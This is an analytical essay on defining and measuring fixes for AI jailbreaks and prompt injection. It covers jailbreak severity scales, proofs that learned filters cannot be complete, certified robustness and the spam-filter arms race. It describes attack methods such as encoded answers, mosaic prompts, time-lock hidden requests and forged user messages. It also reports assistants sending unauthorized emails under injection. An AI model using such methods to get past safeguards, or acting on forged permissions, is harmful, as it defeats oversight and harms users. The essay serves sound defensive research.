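The sum of the four scores determines a level: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak produced one exceptionally dangerous output, if no repair would be available soon, or if attackers could combine it with other known jailbreaks. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic says it will start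 deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

The axes cover most of what someone needs to judge a cost fix. Discoverability concerns D, the cost of obtaining the technique, and ease of weaponization concerns c/p, the cost of making it work. Capability gain affects the value of a success, and breadth affects how many times an attacker can reuse the method. Because discoverability is one of the axes, a jailbreak can become more severe when someone publishes it, even if the model stays the same.

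A score of zero for capability gain ends the assessment at CJS-0, regardless of the other three axes. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, the Amazon bypass would be rated CJS-0, even though asking a model to fix code takes almost no skill. Anthropic drafted the scale just after a dispute in which this rule would have supported its side. The rule is still reasonable, since a jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's existing tools is less urgent than one that does. But the result depends heavily on who chooses the tools for comparison.

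The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several leading AI developers, proposed its own rating system in November 2026. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as similar in style to CVSS. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond closely to three of the four axes in Anthropic's draft.

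Software security uses different systems for different purposes. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* considers Anthropic's proposal alongside CVSS, EPSS and SSVC. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, and SSVC helps an organization decide how soon to act. Anthropic's draft combines some of these questions in a single level. A powerful but secret jailbreak could therefore reach the same level as a weak but public one, even though the two might call for different repairs.

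### When severity falls but the model stays the same

Anthropic's draft includes an example that is hard to classify as fixed or unfixed. It concerns Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging program that a very large number of Java applications used. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on a server by getting the server to log a specially written line of text.

Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model so that it finds Log4Shell. In two versions, this happens in December 2021, when by assumption no other tool can find the flaw, and the jailbreak is severe. In the third, it happens today, when every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak adds no capability and is rated CJS-0. Anthropic points out that the model behaves the same way each time and only the baseline has changed.

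The jailbreak has no instance, technique or class fix, because the same prompt still works. It has no consequence fix either, because servers that still run the old logging program are as exposed as before, and attackers can find them with an ordinary scanner.

The definition of a cost fix causes more trouble. Attackers have no reason to spend even a few minutes on a jailbreak when a free scanner gives them the same answer. The jailbreak takes more effort than it is worth, so it appears to meet the definition even though nobody repaired anything. It seems better to reserve "fix" for changes defenders make to the model or the system around it, and to call this jailbreak moot.

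The distinction matters in practice because a moot jailbreak can become dangerous again. The technique that finds Log4Shell might also find a flaw that no scanner detects, and a later model with the same weakness might find many more. If a developer closes the report because today's score is zero, the technique will still work.

The same question arises over the Amazon report. Anthropic showed that weaker models could match what Fable 5 had done in the reported cases. But the same request, applied to more difficult code, might still have produced vulnerabilities that only a model as capable as Mythos 5 can find. To find out, someone would need to try the technique on flaws the weaker models miss. If Fable 5 found those flaws too, the bypass would no longer be minor.

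The choice of baseline is also contested. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called it an open question that might benefit from more consistent practice across the industry. A later Forum report on cyber risk notes that a capability that counts as advanced today may become part of ordinary defensive practice, which is a good reason to let scores fall over time. But if every developer compares its model with everyone else's, each can score a jailbreak's capability gain as zero because the other models allow the same thing. Attackers would then have a capability that no developer considers its responsibility. A baseline that was fixed at an earlier date or left out other AI models would avoid this, but it would also lead developers to block work that defenders can already do with other tools.

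### A filter that blocks everything

A filter that rejects every request satisfies all five definitions, even though it makes the model useless. It blocks the reported input and every variation, and anyone can verify the class fix by reading a single line of code. No attack succeeds, however much the attacker spends, so none causes harm.

The definitions therefore must also require that the system still does its permitted work. In Heldt and colleagues' contest between AI agents, a defender lost the round if its repair broke the program. Some tests of language models apply a similar condition. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, so a model can't do well just by refusing.

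For a learned defense, the condition is a matter of degree. If a developer reports only the block rate, lowering the classifier's threshold will always look like progress. A claim of a technique fix should therefore come with a false positive rate, measured on the same version of the system. Anthropic acknowledged that its June classifier flagged more harmless requests, but it gave a figure only for the attacks. Sending blocked requests to Opus 4.8 does make each false positive less serious, since the user gets an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal.

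### A defense nobody has attacked

Suppose a developer releases a new safety classifier and nobody has tried to get past it. No attack has succeeded, but the developer can't yet claim an instance or technique fix, because nobody has reported an input or a method. It also can't claim a cost fix without evidence of what an attack would cost.

The developer of an untested defense may be able to show a class fix, as with a parameterized query. Testers can also check a consequence fix without real attackers, by replacing the model with a program that does whatever an attacker wants and seeing whether the surrounding limits hold. Developers have no comparable argument about how a trained classifier will behave, so evidence about it has to come from people or programs that seriously try to break it.

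Fable 5 had plenty of that evidence at its release. Anthropic says that its own teams, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organizations had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Amazon's report still reached the government within three days of the release, but the jailbreak Amazon found was much smaller than the universal one the testers had been looking for. "Nobody has broken it" therefore means little without a description of the kind of break that people were looking for.

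Failed attacks can help establish a cost fix if someone records what they cost. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, priced universal jailbreaks in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* in July 2026. It broke xAI's Grok 4.5 for $58. It found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that one would cost more than $14,000 if it existed. Someone has since reported a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, which a FAR.AI researcher co-wrote. That contradicts the estimate only if the new jailbreak cost less than $14,000 to find.

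Whether $14,000 is enough for a cost fix depends on the attacker. It would deter most individuals, but not a government or a well-funded criminal group. An attacker who used a $14,000 universal jailbreak for a thousand tasks would also reduce the discovery cost to $14 per task, and people who got the technique from someone else would pay none of it.

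## The argument that no learned filter can be complete

During the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic suspected that no developer could currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. A stronger claim is that no learned filter can ever be complete, however much its developers improve the training. The argument for it has four premises:

1. People can write an unlimited number of different inputs.
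2. Whether an input is harmful depends on its meaning and context.
3. Training settles how a filter behaves only on inputs close to its examples.
4. Attackers can keep searching after the developer has set the defense.

The conclusion is that some harmful input will always get through.

### The premises and the objections to them

The number of possible inputs is finite, because every model has a maximum prompt length, but it is far too large to test. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, and nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of them. However, a huge number of inputs doesn't by itself defeat a defense. A parameterized query handles every possible name safely because it doesn't have to recognize the bad ones. A developer can also reduce the number of inputs, for example by limiting pupils to a menu of fifty questions,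 but the school then loses most of what makes a language model useful.

Whether a request is acceptable can depend on context as well as wording. "What is the answer to question 4?" is cheating when a pupil asks it and routine when a teacher does, so a filter that is given only the sentence can't classify both cases correctly. Developers can sometimes avoid this problem by checking a fact instead of interpreting the text. A school's program can look up whether the account belongs to a teacher, and a company's program can check whether an email is going to an outside address. But nobody has such a rule for recognizing dangerous advice.

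*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) argues that a finite set of training examples can't certify how a model will treat the endless ways of encoding one request. An attacker might, for instance, replace letters with lookalikes from another alphabet or add a string of meaningless characters. But trained models do generalize beyond their examples, often well, so a filter without a guarantee could still be right about every input that anyone ever sends. The premise therefore supports the claim that nobody can show a filter to be complete, which is weaker than the claim that the filter misses some attack. Testers can prove the stronger claim for a particular filter by finding an attack that it misses.

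Attackers have the advantage of moving second, but searching takes time. If one wording in a trillion gets past a filter, an attacker guessing blindly at a thousand attempts per second would need about 32 years on average to find one. Real attackers learn from refusals and do much better, but developers can ban accounts and retrain the filter during the search. The argument leaves this out because its conclusion is only that a successful input exists.

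### A proof that perfect virus detection is impossible

The oldest formal result of this kind concerns computer viruses. In *Computer Viruses* (1987), Fred Cohen defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by inserting a copy of itself, possibly altered, into their code. He then asked whether anyone could write a detector that correctly determines, for every program, whether it is a virus.

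Suppose such a detector exists, and call it D. An attacker can then write a program C that contains D and does the following:

- C runs D on C's own code.
- If D answers "virus", C does nothing harmful.
- If D answers "not a virus", C infects another program.

If D answers "virus", C never infects anything, so it isn't a virus and D is wrong. If D answers "not a virus", C infects another program, so it is a virus and D is wrong. So no detector can always be right. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable, meaning no procedure gives the correct answer for every input.

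The proof assumes that D always finishes, that it is right about every program, and that the attacker can put a working copy of D inside C. The general theory also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. Evans points out in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that real computers have finite memory, so in principle one could simulate a program until its state repeats. This is infeasible in practice, because a computer with only 16 kilobytes of memory has 2¹³¹⁰⁷² possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

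A more important limit is that the proof treats false positives and false negatives alike. When D labels the program a virus, the error is a false positive, because the program then does nothing. A cautious developer can accept that error. Fred Cohen ruled out only a detector that makes neither kind of error, so his proof doesn't apply to a filter that blocks some harmless inputs.

Fred Cohen observed that a detector can be written to catch any particular virus, but that some other virus can evade it. One of his example viruses began with the line 1234567. A detector could look for that line, and an attacker could then change it to 123456. He still suggested that defenders might accept some false positives and some missed viruses to catch many others. Antivirus companies make this compromise, and people find their products worth using. Evans titles a section "Impossibility is not Hopeless"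 because a detector can still be right nearly all of the time.

### Encoded answers

C defeats the detector by running it. Text in a prompt doesn't normally run the safety classifier that reads it, so the proof doesn't carry over directly. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) connects the proof to language models through code, since models can read and write programs. Under Rice's theorem, which generalizes the result about viruses, no procedure can decide for every program whether its behavior is of a forbidden kind. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this theorem doesn't technically apply to real machines with limited memory, so they gave a second proof that works for outputs of limited length.

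The second proof is about codes. Suppose a pupil asks the tutoring assistant to move every letter of its answer three places along the alphabet. "Paris" becomes "Sdulv", and the pupil moves the letters back. Glukhov and colleagues make three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible code that the user describes.
- A filter must treat an encoded text as forbidden if the user can decode it.
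- The filter doesn't know which codes the user has.

Some reversible code turns the answer sheet, which the filter forbids, into "Good morning", which it permits. Because the pupil might have that code, the filter must forbid "Good morning" as well. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted output, so the filter must forbid everything or permit everything.

This argument is valid but less alarming than it sounds. To pick the code that turns the answer sheet into "Good morning", the pupil would have to know the answer sheet already. Glukhov and colleagues accept that real attackers would instead use general methods, such as encryption, that don't depend on knowing the output. Encrypted text usually looks like gibberish, and a filter can block unreadable text, though it will also block some harmless material. Anthropic's exchange classifier checks the answer together with the prompt,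 so the user also has to hide the request for a code.

Glukhov and colleagues also describe an attack that needs no code, which they call a mosaic prompt. A user who wants ransomware asks for its parts in separate conversations and then puts them together. Each part is harmless and has ordinary uses, so a filter that judges one conversation at a time can be right about every one while the user still ends up with ransomware. The user needs to know how the parts fit together, but might be able to learn even that from the model. Training the filter better doesn't help, because no single input is harmful.

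### Filters that compute less than the model

A filter has to use much less compute than the model it guards, or the developer would have little reason to use a separate filter. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, an attacker can exploit this difference in compute.

Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a set number of steps which nobody can skip or do in parallel. The solver starts with a number, squares it, keeps the remainder after division by n, and repeats this many times. The number n is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who knows them has a shortcut. For example, if n is 33 and the starting number is 2, someone without the primes squares ten times and arrives at 16. Someone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 first computes (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Ten squarings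 raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 20, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use enormous primes and far more squarings.

The attack then works as follows:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle, solves it with the shortcut, and encrypts a harmful request using the solution as the key.
2. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits. A program that writes innocent prompts normally makes random choices between wordings, and the attacker uses these digits to make the choices instead.
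3. The filter sees a prompt that looks like any other innocent prompt. It would have to solve the puzzle to find the request, and it doesn't have time.
4. The model works out the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

The result depends on time-lock puzzles being as hard as cryptographers believe. The filter must also run significantly faster than the model and let innocent prompts through, and those prompts must vary enough to hide a message. Most importantly, somebody has to build a model that performs the last step. Ball and colleagues proved that such models can exist, but not that any deployed model is one, and they concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. They argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before, citing the theft of over $60 million through an Ethereum smart contract in 2016. This is a reason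 to take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't show how likely a particular filter is to fail.

Ball and colleagues prove a related theorem about output filters, which holds even if the filter runs longer than the model. For that case, however, they define harm so that judging an answer requires solving a puzzle the filter doesn't have time to solve. The theorem is relevant to something like a complex business plan whose consequences nobody can foresee, but much less relevant to a recipe for a known poison.

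Both theorems apply only to filters outside the model. They don't cover the model's safety training or classifiers that read its activations, which can use computation the model has already done. Ball and colleagues take this as a reason to build judgment into the model itself.

The assumptions matter just as much in a more recent proof. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) studies wrappers that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. For example, prompts might be arranged along a line by danger score, with those below 0.5 counting as safe. The wrapper must leave safe prompts unchanged, and it must be continuous, meaning it turns similar prompts into similar prompts. It therefore leaves prompts scoring 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Because it can't jump suddenly, it also leaves the prompt at 0.5 unchanged, even though that prompt isn't safe.

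Bhatt and colleagues verified the theorem with a proof checker, so the conclusion certainly follows from its premises. But an ordinary safety classifier does make a sudden jump, since it passes a prompt just below its threshold and blocks one just above. Bhatt and colleagues expressly exclude such classifiers, output filters and safety training, which together make up most of the defenses that developers use.

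### No built-in boundary between instructions and data

The argument against a complete defense is different for prompt injection because it is based on how language models work. In his December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts them with databases, where a parameterized query keeps commands and data apart. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can mark which parts of a prompt are data or train the model to favor instructions over documents, but David C regards these methods as attempts to add a distinction that the technology doesn't have.

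David C compares the model to a confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into misusing privileges the attacker lacks. Programmers can normally fix a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of expecting a complete fix. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. He says there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never be fixed as completely as SQL injection has been, which is a more cautious prediction than the slogans it has inspired.

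Pant and colleagues tried to turn this into a theorem. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and it uses the same list whether the token comes from the developer or from a stranger's web page. Suppose someone has to tell from the model's internal numbers whether a piece of text came from a trusted source, and both answers are equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

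½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of text are. It is 1 if their representations never overlap and 0 if they have exactly the same distribution. At a TV of 0.98, even the best possible method is wrong 1% of the time.

The overlap is obvious for single tokens, since words such as "the" appear in both instructions and documents. But a model also uses a token's position and the text around it. Pant and colleagues assume that the resulting representations still overlap. They give reasons, including attacks that have worked on real models, but no proof. The theorem also doesn't cover models that process instructions and data separately, or systems in which an outside program decides which actions to allow.

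Researchers have started to change the design. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a model that rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, so the same word is represented differently in an instruction and in a document. In tests on several versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral, this improved the separation of instructions from data and made prompt injection succeed less often. Developers can therefore change the lack of a boundary between the two in current designs. The rotation still provides a weaker guarantee than a parameterized query, because it only marks which text is data, and the model's training determines how it handles that text. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent failures, likewise finds that defenses have reduced the risk without solving the problem in general.

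### Claims that an agent cannot check

Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data wouldn't stop an attacker who lies. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The email contains no hidden command. If the approval is real, the agent should act on it, and if the sender made it up, the email is an attack. An agent that ignores every claim in an email will also ignore genuine approvals.

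The theorem covers a pair of situations in which the agent sees the same information, but acting is right in one and wrong in the other. If the agent acts with probability p, it falls for the attack with probability p and refuses the legitimate request with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates always add up to 1. More training can't lower this total, because the agent has no information that distinguishes the two cases. For example, if the requests are for refunds, an agent that pays only 10% of the fraudulent ones will also refuse 90% of the genuine ones that look identical.

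Unlike the proof by Ball and colleagues, this one doesn't require a specially built model. It does require two situations that the agent can't tell apart, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state in an appendix that such pairs may not exist in every deployment. If the agent can look up the approval in the company's own records, it can tell the two situations apart and the theorem doesn't apply. No critic seems to have published a reply to the paper, but this is the obvious objection. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian still expect the problem to grow, because attackers can keep inventing new claims and each method of checking covers only some of them.

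They also ran experiments with an email assistant whose user had asked only for things like summaries, using pairs of emails that differed in one clause. The attack claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply, while the neutral email merely said that a reply would be fine. Two of Meta's prompt-injection detectors could hardly tell them apart. AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen neutral email, was 0.43 for one and 0.59 for the other, where guessing gives 0.5. The detectors were given only the email, but whether a claim of permission is false depends on what the user said.

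An attacking program then rewrote the emails, using feedback from each failed attempt. It got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorized email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. Its most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it in the thread. The rewritten emails also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases.

The setup favored the attacker. The attacking program could read the assistant's instructions, which were to send emails directly when appropriate and not to ask the user first. Asking the user is the simplest way to check whether a permission is forged, so the 96.7% applies to agents that have to decide alone. Another experiment, with no attacker, suggests that clearer instructions can remove some of the ambiguity. When users said explicitly that outside communication needed their approval, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stopped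 sending unauthorized messages to outsiders, and the rate for GPT-5.2 fell from 65% to 12%.

### A guarantee for small changes to an image

For image classifiers, researchers have found a way to guarantee that no attack up to a certain size will work. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Jeremy Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a "smoothed" classifier around any existing one. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the original classifier on each copy, and returns the most common label.

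An attacker who changes the image slightly also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. The new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, so the vote can change only by a limited amount. With two possible labels, the winner can't change as long as the attacker's change is smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p is the winning label's share of the vote, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels, with brightness measured from 0 to 1.

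Suppose σ is 0.5 and the label "cat" wins 99% of the vote. Then R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. If an attacker makes a change of size 0.5, "cat" still gets at least 91% of the vote, whatever the classifier's internals. At size 1.0 it gets at least 63%, and at 1.16 it is no longer guaranteed to win. A change of size 1.0 can turn one pixel from black to white or alter a thousand pixels by 8 steps out of 255 each.

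This holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet, so training can be part of a defense with a guarantee. But the classifier can test only a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with very high confidence, not certainty. It also ensures only that the label won't change, and the label may have been wrong to begin with. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified a correct label for 49% of images against changes of up to size 0.5, and for 12% at size 3.0. They also proved that R is the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone.

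### Why the guarantee does not cover rewording

The first obstacle is that text can't be changed by tiny amounts, as the brightness of a pixel can. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) makes this point about the noise used in smoothing, which needs a continuous scale. Researchers can get around this by deleting or replacing pieces of text at random. A harder problem is that the amount of wording changed is a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed. A small change to an image nearly always leaves it showing the same thing, but deleting the word "not" from a sentence can reverse its meaning, and a paraphrase can replace every word and preserve it. The pupil who asks for a play in which a teacher reads out the answers has changed most of the wording of the original request but wants the same thing.

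Some certificates for text do work within their limits. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes erase-and-check, a defense against attackers who add strange-looking tokens to a harmful request to confuse the model. Erase-and-check removes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time, up to a set number, and runs a safety filter on every shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, the system blocks the prompt. When an attacker has added no more than that number of tokens to the end, one of the shortened versions must be the original request, so the attack can't succeed if the filter recognizes that request as harmful.

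Using Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues could guarantee detection of 92% of harmful prompts with up to 20 added tokens, and the system correctly passed 97% of safe prompts. The number of checks grows quickly if the attacker can put tokens anywhere. For a 100-token prompt, allowing for three such tokens requires checking 166,751 versions, and allowing for twenty requires more than 10²⁰. The guarantee doesn't apply to an attacker who rewrites the request instead of adding to it, because erasing tokens won't recover the original request.

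Other text certificates have similar gaps. SmoothLLM is a defense that randomly alters characters in a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this assumption rarely holds and replaces it with a weaker one, that the attack then fails with at least a stated probability. *CluCERT* (2025) argues that earlier smoothing methods for text are ineffective against attacks that preserve meaning, and proposes a certificate designed to follow the input's core meaning more closely.

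### Which kinds of fix remain possible

The argument is strongest against a class fix when the class is defined by meaning, as in "all requests for dangerous advice" or "all prompt injections". If the same input can be harmful or harmless and the filter has no way to tell which, no filter can block every harmful case and still pass the harmless ones. The argument is weaker for other inputs, because nobody has proved that every learned filter for them must have a hole, though nobody knows how to show that a particular filter has none. In either case, the developer can't honestly claim a class fix.

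The argument doesn't rule out class fixes for narrower classes defined by form. Erase-and-check, for example, provides one for harmful requests that the filter already recognizes, followed by up to 20 added tokens. An instance fix is also still possible, since a filter can store the reported input and reject it. A technique fix remains possible because it only has to meet a block rate. The argument doesn't affect consequence fixes either, because they assume the attack succeeds.

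A fix that makes attacks take more effort is also compatible with every proof described here, but none of them helps a developer show that a filter achieves this. The attacker in Ball and colleagues' proof can produce working prompts efficiently, but only against a model built to decode them. The other results show that errors exist, but not how long an attacker would need to find and exploit one. Developers have to measure that effort for a deployed filter.

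## What happened to spam filters

Email providers have relied on learned filters since the early 2000s, against senders who profit from getting past them. That is long enough to see how individual defenses aged and why email stayed usable even though no filter caught everything.

### How a filter scores a message

Many early filters used naive Bayes, a method that learns from messages people have labeled as spam or legitimate. For each word, the filter divides the share of spam containing it by the share of legitimate mail containing it. To score a new message, the filter starts with the odds that any incoming message is spam and multiplies them by the ratio for each word in the message. It blocks the message if the result exceeds a threshold.

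In an invented example, half of all mail is spam, so the starting odds that a message is spam are 1 to 1. The filter blocks any message whose odds rise above 10 to 1. A spammer sends an advertisement containing "pills" and "discount", then tries again with three innocent words added at the bottom.

| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Ratio | Odds of spam so far |
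|---|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 5% | 0.1% | 50 | 50 to 1 |
| discount | 8% | 1% | 8 | 400 to 1 |
| meeting | 1% | 5% | 1/5 | 80 to 1 |
| Thursday | 1% | 4% | 1/4 | 20 to 1 |
| attached | 2% | 6% | 1/3 | 6.7 to 1 |

The filter blocks the first version at odds of 400 to 1 and delivers the second at 6.7 to 1, although both contain the same advertisement. The method is called "naive" because it treats every word as independent evidence, so "meeting" counts equally toward a message being legitimate in a real invitation and in a list of stray words under an advertisement.

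### Finding the right words

The attack depends on choosing words that the filter associates with legitimate mail. John Graham-Cumming first added random words to spam, and only 0.04% of the messages got through (*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Virus Bulletin, 2006). He then put a remote image in each message, which told him when a message had reached the user, and trained a second filter on the words that worked. After sending 10,000 messages to one person, he had a short list of words that got spam through. Email programs can stop this version of the attack by not loading remote images, which cuts off the feedback without changing the filter.

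Wittel and Wu (2004), in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, padded a short advertisement for a spyware remover with between 10 and 400 words, making 1,000 versions at each length. They tested these on two free filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, trained on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages. CRM114 caught every version. But SpamBayes, which sorts mail into spam, legitimate and unsure, labeled 943 of the 1,000 versions legitimate when they added 100 common English words, and all 1,000 when they added 200. Random dictionary words were less effective, and adding 400 of them got only 858 versions through.

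The numbers depend on the setup. Meyer (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, reran the test for the SpamBayes developers' mailing list. With 50 common words added, 319 of 1,000 versions passed as legitimate, whereas none had passed in Wittel and Wu's test. But Meyer's filter was also less certain about the original advertisement. Virus Bulletin notes another criticism, that Wittel and Wu's messages had minimal headers even though most filters of this type rely heavily on headers.

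An attacker with an account behind the filter can test which words help spam get through. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) describes a search that starts with a legitimate message and changes it into spam one word at a time until the filter classifies it as spam. The attacker then adds each word in a dictionary separately to this message, which only just counts as spam. Any word that gets the message delivered is a good word. A slower version also identifies the strongest good words.

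Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled. One used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, which sets all the word weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail. The table shows how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam past the filters.

| Attack | Naive Bayes: words added | Naive Bayes: test messages sent | Maximum entropy: words added | Maximum entropy: test messages sent |
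|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing from public collections of text and spam | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Using the first good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Using the strongest good words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

On ordinary mail, the maximum entropy filter let through 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter. But it was easier to defeat once the attacker could send test messages, because it gave a few words very large weights. A developer who compared the two on a static test would have chosen the more vulnerable one.

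Lowd and Meek set both filters to block 10% of the mail labeled legitimate, a high rate that partly reflects users' labeling mistakes. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters were even more vulnerable.

Whether 60,000 test messages is too many depends on how much spam the attacker can deliver afterward. Lowd and Meek point out that sending 100,000 would be reasonable to get 10 million spam messages delivered, while even 10,000 might be too many against a filter that protects 1,000 accounts. A large provider with one filter for everyone is therefore the more attractive target, because the attacker can use what the tests reveal to deliver more messages.

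### What retraining achieves

Training on the reported message alone hardly helped. When Wittel and Wu added the original advertisement to SpamBayes' training data, the number of versions with 100 added common words that passed the filter fell from 943 to 735 out of 1,000. With 200 added words, all 1,000 still passed.

Training on padded messages worked far better. Lowd and Meek padded the spam in half of their test mail, retrained both filters on it and tested them on the other half. Before retraining, the attacks had reduced the amount of blocked spam by 63% to nearly 100%. Afterward, the filters blocked padded spam about as well as they had originally blocked ordinary spam, with a difference of at most 1.4%.

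In that experiment, however, the attacker didn't search for new words against the retrained filter. Lowd and Meek write that they "assume (and hope!)" developers can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists. They also considered having the filter answer inconsistently to confuse the search, but an attacker could send more test messages to average out the noise. Frequent retraining was the only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective.

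In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues tried to anticipate the attacker. They modeled spam filtering as a game in which the spammer gains 20 points for each spam delivered and loses one point for each word added. Their filter works out which disguise for any spam loses the spammer the fewest points. When a message arrives, the filter accounts for both the chance that a spammer wrote it as it stands and the chance that it is a disguised version of a more obvious spam.

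They tested this on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 once the spammer added words. The new filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the new filter missed 164 and the ordinary filter missed 408. Lowd and Meek thought the assumptions were unrealistic, because the spammer knows everything about the original filter and attacks it perfectly but doesn't know that the filter has changed.

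Dalvi and colleagues had a spammer and a filter play repeated rounds under simplified rules, and the game never settled. The spammer added innocent-looking words, and the filter learned to associate them with spam. The spammer then dropped those words, and after another round of training the filter treated them as innocent again. Performance alternated between two levels. A filter that learns only from the latest mail is therefore prone to regressions.

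Retraining also gives attackers a new target. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) showed that an attacker who controls 1% of the training messages can make SpamBayes useless. The attacker sends spam full of ordinary words, and the filter learns to treat those words as suspicious. A more focused version made the filter block particular messages the victim wanted to receive.

### How long hand-written rules lasted

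SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, combines learned scoring with hundreds of hand-written rules, such as one that looks for misspellings of "Viagra". It adds points for each rule that a message matches and marks the message as spam if the total is above a set limit, usually five. Since each rule targets a known trick, researchers can run the rules over old spam to see how long spammers kept using each trick.

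Pu and Webb (2006) studied three years of archived spam, averaging about 39,000 messages a month, in *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques*. Irwin and Friedman give Pu and Webb's counts in *Spam Construction Trends*. Of 495 techniques, 236 (48%) disappeared or nearly disappeared during the study, and 64 (13%) persisted alongside the rules that detected them. The other 195 fluctuated or showed mixed patterns.

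Irwin and Friedman repeated the analysis on 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007 and classed 51% of the techniques as extinct and 31% as persistent. The agreement on extinction is weaker than it looks, because Pu and Webb hadn't published their exact criteria and Irwin and Friedman had to write their own. Under the new criteria, some techniques that had always been rare also counted as extinct.

Spammers can also abandon a technique for reasons unrelated to the filter. Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, ran six SpamAssassin releases, from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages collected between 1998 and 2010. The rules introduced in a release generally matched less spam after it came out, which suggests that spammers noticed. One trick involving invalid Outlook message identifiers fell from 23% of spam to 1% once SpamAssassin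 had a rule for it. Tricks that used HTML code to hide words also declined, but the decline began in late 2003, before SpamAssassin had rules for them, so its rules can't be the whole explanation.

Other techniques became more common after SpamAssassin started detecting them. Illegal characters in the subject line, for example, went from 1% of spam to 5%. This can happen because matching one rule usually adds only some of the points needed to block a message, so the spam can still get through.

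The rate at which developers removed rules is another measure of how long a rule stays useful. The October 2002 release had 655 rules, and by July 2003 the developers had removed 347 of them, or 53%. In each of the next four releases that Guerra and colleagues examined, developers removed between 26% and 53% of the previous release's rules. They may have removed some for other reasons, such as false positives, but they clearly did not treat their rules as permanent fixes.

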